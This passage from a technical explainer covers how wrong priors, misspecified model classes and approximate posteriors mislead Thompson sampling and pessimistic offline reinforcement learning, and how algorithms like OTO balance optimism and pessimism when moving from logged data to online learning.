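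Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, point out that this screening also makes a good prior valuable. With thousands of news articles and few readers, an agent can't test every article. On average, Thompson sampling plays an arm less than once in T rounds if the arm's prior chance of being best is below 1/T. But an arm the prior screens out produces no data that could correct the prior.

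This example is consistent with the standard guarantees, under which Thompson sampling's average regret shrinks to zero for any prior that doesn't rule out the truth. Cai and colleagues explain that those guarantees apply when the problem and the prior stay fixed as the number of rounds grows, whereas in the example the prior gets worse as T increases. If the one-in-a-million prior stayed fixed, the agent would eventually try the good arm, after about a million rounds on average.

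### How far a slightly wrong prior can mislead

Priors that are only slightly wrong call for a different measure. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that nature draws the arms' means from one prior while the agent uses another. They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. If the means never differ by more than B, the agent's expected loss compared with Thompson sampling under the correct prior is at most

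2T²B × (distance between the priors).

The two factors of T arise as follows:

1. In any round, the two agents' action probabilities differ by no more than the distance between their posteriors. On average, that is at most twice the distance between the priors.
2. Over T rounds, the probability that the misled agent departs from what the other would have done is therefore at most 2T times the distance between the priors.
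3. Once it has departed, it can lose up to B in each of up to T rounds.

With means between 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.001, the bound is 0.2 for 10 rounds and 20 for 100. At 500 rounds it reaches 500, the most an agent could lose, so the result is most useful for short tasks, such as recommending a few articles before a reader leaves the site.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the factor T² is unavoidable in the worst case, using examples with many more arms than rounds. For the version with k draws, both bounds grow in proportion to k. Extra draws make the algorithm more optimistic, but each one is another chance to act on a model that the wrong prior overweights, so they also make it more sensitive to a wrong prior in the worst case.

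An agent that faces many similar tasks can estimate the prior from earlier ones. In simulations with six arms and ten rounds per task, an agent that learned only each arm's average value did better than one using a standard prior, but its performance levelled off well below that of an agent given the correct prior. An agent that also learned how the arms' values vary together, from 5,000 tasks set aside for exploration, performed nearly as well as the one given the correct prior.

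Cai and colleagues obtain a bound that doesn't get worse with time. They measure the difference between priors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL from the true prior to the agent's, for a single arm. With k independent arms and rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per round is at most

√(k log k/(2T)) + √(k·KL/2).

With ten arms, 10,000 rounds and a divergence of 0.001, this is about 0.03 + 0.07. Over 10,000 rounds, the T² bound gives no guarantee unless the total variation distance is below 0.00005. The new bound is weaker when there are more arms or when the prior nearly rules out something that happens, which makes the divergence large. If a tenth of all risky arms in the earlier example are good, the divergence is about 1 per arm and the bound gives no guarantee. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach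 to problems in which the agent sees new information about the situation before each choice.

The second term in the bound doesn't shrink as T grows. In ordinary statistics, enough data usually outweigh a poor prior, but here the prior also affects which data the agent gets.

### When no model in the set is right

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies all possible outcomes of Thompson sampling with two arms and two models, both of which may be wrong. If both models recommend the same arm, the agent plays it forever, even if the other arm is better.

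Call the model that recommends arm 1 the arm-1 model, and the other the arm-2 model. Let μ_i be the true mean of arm i, x_i the arm-1 model's prediction for it and y_i the arm-2 model's. With bell-curve noise of standard deviation one, each pull of arm i changes the log of the odds in favour of the arm-1 model by an average of

D_i = ½[(μ_i − y_i)² − (μ_i − x_i)²].

D_i is positive if the arm-1 model's prediction for arm i is closer to the truth. If the arm-1 model currently has probability π, the agent pulls arm 1 with probability π, so the expected change in a round is πD₁ + (1 − π)D₂. The signs of D₁ and D₂ determine the long-run behaviour.

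In all the examples below, the true means are 0.5 for arm 1 and 1.0 for arm 2, so arm 2 is better.

| Case | Arm-1 model | Arm-2 model | D₁ | D₂ | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | (0.5, 0.2) | (0, 1.0) | 0.125 | −0.32 | Settles on one arm |
| Uniform dominance | (1.0, 0.9) | (1.2, 1.5) | 0.12 | 0.12 | Settles on arm 1 |
| Self-defeating | (2.0, 1.0) | (0.5, 3.0) | −1.125 | 2.0 | Switches for ever |

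In the self-confirming case, pulling the arm a model recommends produces evidence for that model. In this example, each model predicts the average reward of its recommended arm exactly and underestimates the other arm's. An agent that comes to trust the arm-1 model keeps pulling arm 1, sees the average of 0.5 that the model predicts, and never learns that arm 2 yields 1.0 instead of 0.2. The agent eventually becomes certain of one of the two models, and its average loss per round is 0.5 if it settles on the arm-1 model and 0 if it settles on the arm-2 model.

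The expected change in the odds is zero when the arm-1 model has a probability of 0.72. Above this tipping point, belief tends to drift towards the arm-1 model, and below it towards the arm-2 model, although early random outcomes can push it past that point. If belief is treated as changing continuously, an agent that starts undecided has about a 28 percent chance of locking onto the worse arm, and one that starts 90 percent sure of the arm-1 model has about a 78 percent chance. An appendix to the paper gives the tipping point as the probability of ending up with the arm-1 model, but under the paper's own theorem that probability depends on the prior.

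Under uniform dominance, one model predicts both arms better, and the agent becomes certain of that model from any starting point. Dai and colleagues list the average regret in this case as zero, but that holds only if the model ranks the better arm higher. In the table, the arm-1 model's predictions are closer to the truth on both arms, but it ranks the arms in the wrong order, so the agent loses 0.5 per round forever.

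In the self-defeating case, playing the arm that looks best under a model lowers the agent's belief in that model. The arm-1 model predicts a reward of 2.0 from arm 1, but the agent gets about 0.5, so its belief shifts to the arm-2 model. That model predicts 3.0 from arm 2, but the agent gets about 1.0, so its belief shifts back. Dai and colleagues prove that the belief never settles, but its distribution does, meaning the share of time that the agent spends at each degree of confidence.

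The agent's belief doesn't drift toward either model in the long run, so the average change in the log odds must be zero. If α is arm 1's share of the pulls, then αD₁ + (1 − α)D₂ = 0, which gives α = 0.64. The agent loses 0.32 per round on average, more than the 0.25 it would lose by choosing arms with a coin toss. It pulls arm 1, the worse arm, more often because each pull gives less evidence against the model that favours it. That model is off by 1.5 on arm 1, while the model that favours arm 2 is off by 2.0 on arm 2.

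### Which mistakes the data correct

As with optimism, an agent that overrates the arm it chooses tends to learn its mistake from the data. But if it underrates an arm it hasn't tried, it may never find out, like the optimistic agent with the medium dose. A pessimistic agent avoids arms it is uncertain about, so it collects even less of the evidence it would need to correct its beliefs.

The rule has limits. Refuting a model helps only if the set contains a better one, and in the self-defeating example the agent moves to another model that is too optimistic about a different arm. An overly optimistic belief can also survive when the alternative is even more optimistic. In the uniform-dominance example, the agent expects 1.0 from arm 1 and keeps getting 0.5, but the other model predicts 1.2. Bayes' rule only compares the models in the set with each other, so it can't show that all of them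 fit badly.

Dai and colleagues apply the classification to a monopolist that learns about demand while setting prices. Suppose the firm thinks each unit increase in price reduces sales by one unit, when the true figure is two. It is unsure how strong overall demand is and considers a high-demand model, which recommends a price of 6, and a low-demand model, which recommends 4. If true demand is 15 minus twice the price, the numbers are as follows.

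| Price | High-demand model's prediction | Low-demand model's prediction | True average sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

At the high price, sales are closer to what the low-demand model predicts, so the firm cuts its price. At the low price, they are closer to what the high-demand model predicts, so it raises the price again. Demand stays the same throughout. The firm spends half its time at each price, by the balance argument, and earns an average of 23 per period, while keeping the price at 4 would earn 28. In this model, a firm that overestimates its customers' price sensitivity settles on one price instead of cycling, but that price may be the wrong one.

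### Equilibrium, cycles and patience

Economists call the points where such a learner can settle Berk–Nash equilibria, a concept Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. In such an equilibrium, the agent's action is the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs include only the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the data this action produces. These models can be arbitrarily wrong about actions the agent doesn't take.

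Both end points of the self-confirming example are equilibria of this kind. If the agent always pulls arm 1, the model that predicts 0.5 for it fits best, and arm 1 is optimal under that model. The same holds for arm 2 and the model that predicts 1.0. Thompson sampling reaches each equilibrium with a certain probability, which the equilibrium concept alone doesn't provide.

The self-defeating example has no Berk–Nash equilibrium in which the agent always pulls the same arm. It does have one with random choices, in which the agent pulls arm 1 in 64 percent of rounds and gives the arm-1 model a probability of 5/7, at which the two arms look equally good. Thompson sampling also pulls arm 1 in 64 percent of rounds, but its belief does not converge to 5/7. Dai and colleagues therefore place this case outside the Berk–Nash framework.

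They credit the discovery of such cycles to Yaw Nyarko, who showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can keep changing its price forever. The effect doesn't require random sampling. The signs of D₁ and D₂ depend only on the models and the truth, so the same push towards or away from certainty occurs under other rules based on the posterior. The rule does affect how much time the agent spends on each arm and how likely it is to end up with each model.

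An agent's patience can also keep its beliefs from converging. Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack (2017) studied a learner whose prior excludes the truth. They found that beliefs converge when the agent is myopic, meaning it considers only its immediate reward, but may not when it is patient. A patient agent will give up some reward now for information it can use later, so it keeps experimenting when a myopic one would stop. The agent in Dai and colleagues' model, by contrast, doesn't plan ahead, and its beliefs cycle entirely because of the feedback between beliefs and data.

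With more than two models, an agent can discard some and keep switching among the rest. Dai and colleagues calculate that if the average changes in the odds were random and symmetric around zero, the evidence could balance across all M models with probability 2^(1 − M), which is one half for two models and about 0.2 percent for ten. An agent with a long list of wrong models will therefore usually discard all but one or a few.

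*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, 2025) shows that the agent discards clearly inferior models exponentially fast, whatever actions it takes, but its decisions can still be poor. In one simulation, the reward curve was a smooth hill with a dip at the top, and the agent considered only hills without a dip. The model it ended up finding most probable differed between runs, and its average loss stayed above zero.

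### When the agent can only approximate its posterior

Even with a good prior and a correct set of models, the agent may be unable to compute its posterior exactly, as is usual with neural networks and other complex models. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, prove that even a small error can make regret grow in proportion to T if it persists in every round. This can happen in two ways.

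An approximate posterior can be too spread out. Suppose the exact posterior is certain that arm 1 is best, but the agent's approximate draws still favour arm 2 one time in ten. The divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. It stays that small for ever, while the agent keeps wasting a tenth of its pulls on arm 2.

An approximation can also be too narrow. Suppose the exact posterior gives arm 2 a 90 percent chance of being best, but the approximation leaves out every model in which arm 1 is best, so the agent pulls arm 2. The divergence in the other direction, from the approximation to the posterior, is again about 0.105. If those pulls provide no information about which arm is better, the exact posterior stays at 90 percent, the error stays the same size, and the agent never tries arm 1.

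Phan and colleagues illustrate both problems with two arms worth 0.6 and 0.5 and a prior that favours the worse one. Over 100 rounds, an agent that sampled from too wide a distribution and one that sampled from too narrow a one both had higher regret than exact Thompson sampling. The agent with the narrower distribution mostly stuck to the worse arm.

Occasional random pulls fix the narrow approximation but not the wide one. If the agent picks a random arm with probability 1/t in round t, it makes only about 14 such pulls in a million rounds, yet their number grows without limit. Under standard conditions, the exact posterior then becomes certain of the best arm. The agent must come to favor that arm too, because the divergence from the approximation to the posterior is bounded and would become very large if the agent kept choosing an arm that the posterior had almost ruled out. The average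 regret shrinks to zero even if the allowed divergence is large, although the theorem doesn't establish how quickly.

Cai and colleagues discuss a cruder shortcut, in which the agent asks a sequence model, such as a language model, to predict only the next outcome of each action and then acts greedily on one sampled prediction. This ignores how much the agent could learn from an action. Suppose one coin is fair and another always lands on the same, unknown side. Both have a one-half probability of heads on the next toss, but one toss of the second coin reveals how it will always land, while a toss of the fair coin reveals nothing about later tosses. An agent that samples only the next outcome can't tell the two coins apart, and its regret can grow in proportion to T. Cai and colleagues' method instead has the model generate all the outcomes the agent hasn't seen, each conditioned on the ones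 before it, and picks the action with the best average. If the sequence model is accurate, this is exactly Thompson sampling.

A few random pulls can repair a narrow approximation, but they don't correct an agent whose models are wrong. In the self-confirming example, once the agent has settled on arm 1, each pull of arm 1 adds 0.125 to the log odds in favor of the wrong model, the arm-1 model, and each pull of arm 2 subtracts 0.32. The agent therefore loses confidence in the arm-1 model only if more than 28 percent of its pulls go to arm 2. With fewer, it grows more confident in that model, even though about 25 pulls of arm 2 alone would be enough to show that arm 2's mean is nowhere near 0.2.

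## How does pessimism fail when the model class is wrong?

A pessimistic agent lowers its value estimates by a penalty that is larger where it has less data. When the model class is wrong, an estimate can be far off even where data are plentiful and the penalty is close to zero. Also, an agent that avoids an action it underrates never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate.

### A lower bound above the truth

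Suppose a factory has logged a machine running equally often at three speeds. The noise has standard deviation 0.5, and the agent's model class contains only linear functions of speed. The table shows the lower end of the 95 percent interval for three log sizes, ignoring sampling error in the fitted line.

| Speed | True mean | Fitted line | 100 runs per speed | 1,000 runs per speed | 10,000 runs per speed |
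|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.411 | 0.472 | 0.491 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.443 | 0.482 | 0.494 |
| Fast | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.411 | 0.472 | 0.491 |

The lower value for medium speed is well above the true mean of 0.30, and it rises with more data. The interval includes 0.30 only if the whole log has about 24 runs or fewer.

The penalty also pushes the agent towards the worst speed. A fitted line is most certain in the middle of the data, so medium speed gets the smallest penalty and has the highest value after the penalty. An optimist would pick slow or fast, which are the best choices. Sampling error tilts the line a little, but the pessimist still picks medium speed with about 65 percent of logs, however large they are. When it does, it earns 0.30 per run, while the policy that produced the log averaged 0.50, so the guarantee that the pessimist will do nearly as well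 as the old policy also fails.

The proof of the pessimist's inequality breaks where it assumes that every interval contains the true mean. Suppose the wrong model class makes the chosen arm's estimate too high by b_a and the best arm's estimate too low by b_*. The same four steps then give

μ* − μ_a ≤ 2w_* + b_a + b_*.

In the factory, b_a is 0.2 and b_* is 0.1, and the agent loses exactly their sum, 0.3, by running at medium speed. More data shrink only the first term.

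### Poor coverage and long horizons

In multi-step problems, the agent fits a value function f to the Bellman equation. Two results from Jiang and Xie together show how a lasting error in that fit affects the estimated value of a policy π. Let η be the root-mean-square amount by which f violates the equation on the data.

1. The error in π's estimated value is the average violation along π's own path, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).
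2. The policy may visit badly fitted states up to C_π times as often as they appear in the data, so the violation along its path can be as large as √C_π · η.

The error is therefore at most

√C_π · η/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's value is at most 100. If η is 0.01, the error can reach 1 when C_π is 1, 5 when C_π is 25, and 20 when C_π is 400. If η comes from the limits of the model class, more logged data doesn't reduce these figures.

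Pessimism over all consistent value functions can fail in the same way. The allowed inconsistency shrinks as the log grows, so if the class leaves out the true function, a larger log can eliminate the candidates closest to it. The lowest remaining value may then be higher than the true value.

### Offline learning can fail even with a correct class

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves the (d/2)^H lower bound mentioned earlier with a construction in which errors multiply at each step. With eight features and ten levels, each level has four ordinary states and one special state. One action leads to the special state on the next level down, and the other leads from an ordinary state to the ordinary state directly below it. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the four ordinary ones divided by two,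 so a linear function gives it twice their average value. The ordinary states one level up can reach this special state, so they have the doubled value too, and the special state on their level has twice that. Over ten levels, the value grows by a factor of 1,024.

The log covers every feature direction as evenly as possible, but it contains no special states, and the agent starts in a special state. The value of that starting state is 1 if the ordinary states at the bottom give an average reward of 1/1,024, and 0 if their average reward is 0. Each reward is either +1 or −1, so distinguishing the two cases takes on the order of a million observations, even though every policy's value is exactly linear.

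A small bias grows in the same way. Suppose the bottom states give an average reward of 0.001 and the special states give none. The zero function, which is linear, is then within 0.001 of every true value. But least squares estimates the start's value at about 1.02, when its true value is 0. With an unlimited log, the linear penalty disappears because the log covers every feature direction. A pessimistic agent would therefore turn down a certain reward of 0.5 to enter this problem.

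Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, studies a setting without noise. The agent sees the exact reward and transition probabilities at every recorded point, and a helper who knows the set of possible environments chooses those points in advance. Some problems still need roughly (1/(1 − γ))^d points, where d is the number of features. For γ = 0.9 and d = 6, that is a million. The difficulty comes from the Bellman equation. If φ is the feature vector of a recorded point and φ⁺ is that of the next point, the reward gives information about the weights only in the direction φ − γφ⁺. When φ⁺ = φ/γ, this difference is zero and the observation gives no information about the weights. Some of these problems are easy for an agent that can choose each query after seeing the last result.

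Better coverage of states doesn't solve the problem by itself. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct problems with two actions and a class of two functions that contains the value function of every policy. The data cover every policy with a coefficient of at most 16, but any algorithm still needs on the order of S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, or about a million samples for 10¹⁸ states. The data include states that no policy can reach, and the agent can't tell them from the others. Che compares this to a cleaning robot whose data include records of it sitting on a shelf. When the recorded states and actions do come from real policies, Foster and colleagues prove a similar bound, except that the number of samples may instead be exponential in the coverage coefficient or in 1/(1 − γ).

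### What the positive results assume

The positive results add conditions on the model class, the log or both. This table is based on Che's summary.

| Condition on the model class | What the log covers | Is a polynomial amount of data enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy's values are linear | Every feature direction | No |
| The class contains every policy's values | Every policy | No |
| Every policy's values are linear | Every policy, in complete episodes | Yes |
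| Bellman complete | Every policy | Yes |
| Rewards and transitions are linear | One good policy | Yes |
| Linear and Bellman complete, with linear, deterministic rewards | One good policy | Yes |

Complete episodes help because the agent can add up several recorded rewards before relying on its own estimate of what follows. The bound for complete episodes is polynomial but can still be very large. With eight features, ten steps and a coverage coefficient of 2, it is about 650 billion episodes for an error of 1 out of a possible 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

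Another remedy, from Wang and colleagues, is to evaluate only policies close to the one that produced the log. Their bound on the squared error includes a factor for the mismatch at each step, and these factors multiply. Over ten steps, a factor of 1.1 per step becomes about 2.6, and a factor of 2 becomes 1,024.

All these positive results require their conditions to hold exactly. Steier describes offline learning with a misspecified class as poorly understood and says there is no sharp account of how approximation error, estimation error and coverage trade off against each other.

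### The hot-stove effect

As with Thompson sampling, new data tend to correct overestimates of the actions an agent takes, but not underestimates of the actions it avoids. Researchers who study human learning call this the hot-stove effect. Jerker Denrell and James March named it in 2001 after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. They showed that learners who repeat actions that went well and drop those that went badly become biased against risky and unfamiliar options.

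For example, suppose a learner can take a guaranteed reward of 0.50 or try a new option that pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. It keeps choosing the new option until that option's average falls below 0.50. By a standard result on random walks, it abandons the better option with probability 2/3, often after a single bad result. Only learners that avoid early bad luck try the option long enough to learn its value.

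With a width of 1/√n, a pessimistic agent needs more than 100 observations averaging 0.60 before the lower value exceeds the sure payment of 0.50. If the log has only 20, the agent takes the sure payment and adds nothing to the log. A wrong model class can make this worse by underestimating the uncertain option's value. In the earlier dose example, a straight line valued the medium dose at 0.5 when it was worth 0.9, and a pessimist would subtract a penalty from the 0.5.

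### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Avoiding the unfamiliar can also protect an agent trained on the wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on 15 datasets of simulated walking robots and 15 robot-arm tasks. They averaged the results for each setting over ten random seeds and tested each trained policy in 50 episodes.

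Many agents trained on wrong rewards still behaved well. On several datasets for a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, two provably pessimistic algorithms generally learned good policies from wrong rewards, and in a few cases did better than with the true rewards. With expert data, they performed well or at expert level on all three robots. On the robot-arm tasks, they mostly matched or beat plain imitation of the data. Conservative Q-learning was much more sensitive to wrong rewards, especially on the walker.

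This happens because a sufficiently pessimistic agent maximises the recorded reward only among policies that stay within the data. When a robot falls, its episode ends, so the longest recorded episodes are usually the good ones. The agent assumes the worst about what follows the end of a recorded episode, so it prefers behaviour that can continue. Suppose the false rewards lie between −1 and 0 per step and γ is 0.99. Staying within the data is then worth at least −100, while leaving it immediately is worth −200 if the penalty makes everything outside the data worth −2 per step.

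When Li and colleagues trained the hopper and walker on wrong rewards, they removed the transitions that ended an episode. With those transitions included, a fall would lead to a known future value of zero, which is better than a long series of negative rewards.

The protection thus comes from how people collected the data, and it weakens or disappears when an agent can stay within the data in many different ways. On logs that mixed many policies for the hopper and the walker, agents trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than agents trained on true ones. For a third robot, the half-cheetah, every episode lasts 1,000 steps however badly it goes, and most agents trained on wrong rewards did no better than imitation. On the half-cheetah log that mixed medium and expert behaviour, where scores ranged from 0 to nearly 100, performance fell as the false rewards moved further from the true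 ones. The factory log offers no protection either, because it contains all three speeds.

These results complicate the usual advice to collect varied data. Varied data let an agent find better policies if its rewards are right, but also give it more opportunity to learn bad ones if they aren't. The results also make benchmark comparisons between pessimistic and other methods harder to interpret, since some high scores may come more from the data than from the algorithm. Li and colleagues suggest training each algorithm on wrong rewards as a baseline.

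### Widening the penalty

If the agent knows the misspecification level, it can add an allowance for bias to the penalty. In the factory, the line at 0.45 is within 0.15 of all three true means, so ε is 0.15. With equal numbers of runs at each speed, a least-squares line can be off by at most 0.20 at medium speed and 0.10 at the other two. Subtracting these amounts as well gives lower values, with 1,000 runs per speed, of about 0.28 for medium and 0.37 for slow and fast. All three are now below the true means, and the agent prefers slow or fast.

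A cruder allowance can leave the choice unchanged. The general formula from the analysis of optimism counts an action's own deviation separately from its effect on the fit, which here gives an allowance of 0.30 for medium speed and 0.35 for slow and fast. The lower values become 0.18 for medium and 0.12 for the other two, so the agent still ranks medium first. With either allowance, however, the agent prefers to keep the old mix of speeds, whose average of 0.50 it can estimate directly from the log. It avoids switching entirely to medium speed but also gives up the 0.60 available at slow or fast.

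The same approach works for pessimistic value iteration if the agent adds an allowance b to the penalty at every step. This raises the bound on the loss by 2bH, which is 2 out of a possible 10 when b is 0.1 and H is 10. The extra loss never shrinks, and the bound is valid only if b is large enough. The agent can't verify that from the log alone for actions the log doesn't contain.

### Testing the model on held-out data

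In a one-step problem with plenty of data, an agent can find the bias by comparing its predictions with held-out outcomes. A thousand held-out runs at medium speed would average about 0.30, more than 12 standard errors below the line's prediction of 0.50. The bias is less obvious in the overall average squared error, which would be 0.27 for the line and 0.25 for a model with a separate mean for each speed. The agent should therefore check the errors at the actions it intends to take, which requires held-out data on those actions.

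When a task has several steps, the obvious test can favour the wrong model. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and X then gives a reward of 1 and Y a reward of 0. Two candidate value functions both correctly value the action at 0.5.

| Candidate | Value of X | Value of Y | Squared mismatch, first step | Squared mismatch, second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
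| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The wrong candidate has half the total mismatch because the test penalises the correct one for the randomness of the first step.

Jiang and Xie describe BVFT, a method that can choose between two candidates if one of them is right. It rounds both candidates' predictions and groups all states and actions with the same pair of rounded values. If values range from 0 to 10 and the agent rounds to steps of 0.5, there are about 400 groups, however many states there are. The agent can then fit one value per group and see which candidate agrees better with the result. With more than two candidates, it compares them in pairs. The method needs one nearly correct candidate and a stronger, more complicated form of coverage than usual.

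Steier proposes a simpler warning sign for linear models. The agent fits value functions to data from a random policy and checks whether the mismatch on held-out data grows with the horizon. If it does, the features are probably inadequate. The check needs random-policy data, which a hospital, for example, is unlikely to have.

### Cancelling the bias

Sometimes the agent can remove a bias without measuring it. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that combine a part the model can learn with an arbitrary part that depends on the situation but not on the action. Its method fits differences between rewards for actions taken in the same situation, so the arbitrary part cancels out.

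For example, suppose the recovery rate at one clinic is 0.5 with treatment A and 0.6 with treatment B. At a second clinic of equal size, both rates are 0.3 higher. The second clinic gives A to 80 percent of its patients, and the first gives it to 20 percent. If a model ignores the clinic, its estimated recovery rates are 0.74 for A and 0.66 for B, so A wrongly appears better. Comparisons within each clinic show that B is better by 0.1.

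The method needs at least two actions in each situation, and with linear features it can increase the estimation error. Lee and colleagues find that neither approach is always better in that linear setting. The factory's bias would remain because it depends on the speed, which is the action.

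## What should an agent do that starts from old data and then keeps learning?

Many agents start with logged data and then keep learning. A recommendation system starts with years of recorded clicks and collects more every day, and developers may train a language model cautiously on recorded data before tuning it online. In this offline-to-online setting, the agent receives n_i observations of each arm i, which it did not choose, and then acts for T rounds and sees the results. The problem is offline when T = 1 and close to online when T is very large, so how optimistic or pessimistic the agent should be depends on T.

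### When trying the unfamiliar arm pays

Return to the opening example, but suppose the agent knows that arm A is worth exactly 0.60. It has seen arm B only 4 times. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and no other information, its belief about B is a bell curve around B's average with standard deviation 0.25. Suppose it tries B j times and then keeps whichever arm looks better. Its expected gain over always playing A is

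(T − j) × (expected gain per later round) − j × (0.60 − B's current average).

If B has averaged 0.55, trying it once loses 0.05 on average. It also gives the agent a chance to switch to a better arm, which is worth about 0.024 in each later round. The expected gain therefore exceeds the loss if at least three rounds follow.

| B's average so far | Best number of tries at break-even | Rounds needed |
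|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 29 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 164 |

An agent that can stop choosing B as soon as its results are poor needs somewhat fewer rounds. With the widths from the opening example, an optimist would try B in all three rows even with only one round left, while a pessimist would never try it, however many rounds were left.

In 1956, Bradt and colleagues found the best Bayesian rule for choosing between one known arm and one unknown arm. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) describes it as an index for the unknown arm that depends only on the agent's beliefs about that arm and the number of rounds left. The agent plays the unknown arm while its index is above the known arm's value. The index includes a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the end approaches, and in the last round the index equals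 the plain estimate of the arm's value. In the usual upper confidence bound, the bonus for an unplayed arm instead grows with time.

This rule needs a prior and a known T. Someone who deploys an agent may have neither.

### Comparing the agent with the best arm and with the old policy

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, look for a method that works without a prior. They measure regret against the best arm, as usual, and also against the logging policy. This policy picks each arm as often as it appears in the log, and it may still be in use.

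Optimism has nearly the best possible worst-case regret against the best arm at every horizon, though pessimism matches it when there is only one round. But optimism can do badly compared with the logging policy. Suppose all 10,000 logged observations come from the same one of ten arms. The worst-case losses, ignoring constants and logarithms, are as follows.

| Rounds | Pessimism, against old policy | Optimism, against old policy | Pessimism, against best arm | Optimism, against best arm |
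|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

At 1,000 rounds, the optimistic and pessimistic rules are each ten times worse than the other on one of the two measures. The optimistic rule plays the nine unfamiliar arms most of the time, while the pessimistic rule may never try the best arm. If the log covers all arms equally, the optimistic rule is at least as good on both measures at every horizon, up to logarithmic factors.

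### An exploration budget

In every round, Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm, OTO, chooses between the arm an optimistic algorithm would pick and the arm a pessimistic algorithm would pick. It explores, by choosing the optimistic arm, only while its total reward is sure to stay close to what the pessimistic algorithm would have collected.

Let b be the average confidence width in the log, weighted by how often each arm appears:

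b = (Σ√n_i / n) × √(2 log(k/δ)),

where n is the total number of logged observations. The agent sets a floor g, equal to the highest lower value in the log minus cb, where c is a setting (α in the paper). In each round it adds up three amounts:

- for every past optimistic pull, the current lower value of the arm it pulled, minus g;
- the lower value of the arm the optimist would pull now, minus g;
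- cb times the number of past pessimistic pulls plus the number of rounds still to come.

If the total is positive, the agent pulls the optimist's arm. Otherwise it pulls the pessimist's. A pessimistic pull is worth at least cb more than the floor, because the agent keeps the highest lower value it has computed for each arm. The total also counts safe pulls the agent can make in the remaining rounds, which lets it explore early, when the information is most useful.

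In the opening example, A's lower value was 0.50 and B's was 0.05. With widths of 1/√n_i, b is about 0.115. If c is 0.2, the floor is about 0.477, so the first pull of B could fall 0.427 below the floor. Each later round can make up 0.023 of that shortfall, so the agent tries B only if at least 19 rounds follow. If B keeps averaging 0.55, an optimist would pull B 41 times before returning to A.

| Setting c | Rounds needed for the first try of B | Rounds needed for all 41 |
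|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 180 |
| 1 | 4 | 41 |

With c = 0 the agent is a pure pessimist, and with a very large c it is nearly a pure optimist. Sentenac and colleagues got their best results with c between 0.1 and 1.

### What the budget guarantees

With high probability, after T rounds the agent has fallen behind the logging policy by at most

T(1 + c)b.

The pessimist's bound is Tb. OTO's regret against the best arm is at most a term of the same order as the optimist's bound, plus an extra term of about 12k log(k/δ)/(cb) that grows with T only through logarithms. A larger c reduces this extra term but weakens the protection against doing worse than the old policy.

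The theorem states the first bound for every round up to T, but when T is known, the proof establishes it only for round T. The agent explores early and relies on later rounds to make up any losses, so stopping it early can leave it further behind the old policy than the bound allows. In the example with c = 0.2 and 20 rounds, it pulls B first. If B is worth only 0.05 and A is worth 0.60, the agent is 0.53 behind the old policy after one round, while the bound allows only 0.14.

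If T is unknown, the agent plans for 2 rounds, then 4, then 8, and so on. The horizon it uses to justify exploration is then at most twice the time already elapsed. The bound t(1 + 2c)b therefore holds after every round t, which makes this version safer when the agent's owner may withdraw it at any time.

### Experiments with simulated arms and advertisements

Sentenac and colleagues simulated two bandit problems with 20 arms each. In both, the log held 200 observations of each of ten arms with a mean reward of 0.5 and none of the other ten. The unlogged arms all had a mean reward of 0.25 in the first problem, while one of them had a mean reward of 0.75 in the second. They ran each problem 200 times, for 200 and for 2,000 rounds.

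In the first problem, pessimism was the better rule at both horizons. OTO explored briefly until its budget ran out, then followed the pessimistic rule. In the second, the pessimist lost 0.25 per round, or 50 over 200 rounds and 500 over 2,000. The optimist still did worse over 200 rounds because it was testing bad arms, but far better over 2,000. OTO had to switch to pessimism over 200 rounds but not over 2,000. When OTO wasn't given the horizon, it explored again each time it doubled its estimate of the horizon, which increased its regret.

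The guarantees explain little of this success. With 2,000 rounds and the paper's settings (c = 0.2, δ = 1/T²), the bound allows the agent to fall behind by 0.51 per round, which is more than the old policy's reward of 0.5 per round.

A second experiment used more than 11 million records of mobile advertisements. The arms were models that predict which advertisement a user will click. One model had been choosing the advertisements, and its choices produced the log. When one of the new models was better than the old one, pessimism did better over 3,000 rounds and optimism did better over 300,000. When all the new models were worse, pessimism did better over both lengths, but by a smaller margin over 300,000 rounds. With c at 0.3 or 1, OTO nearly matched the better rule in every case.

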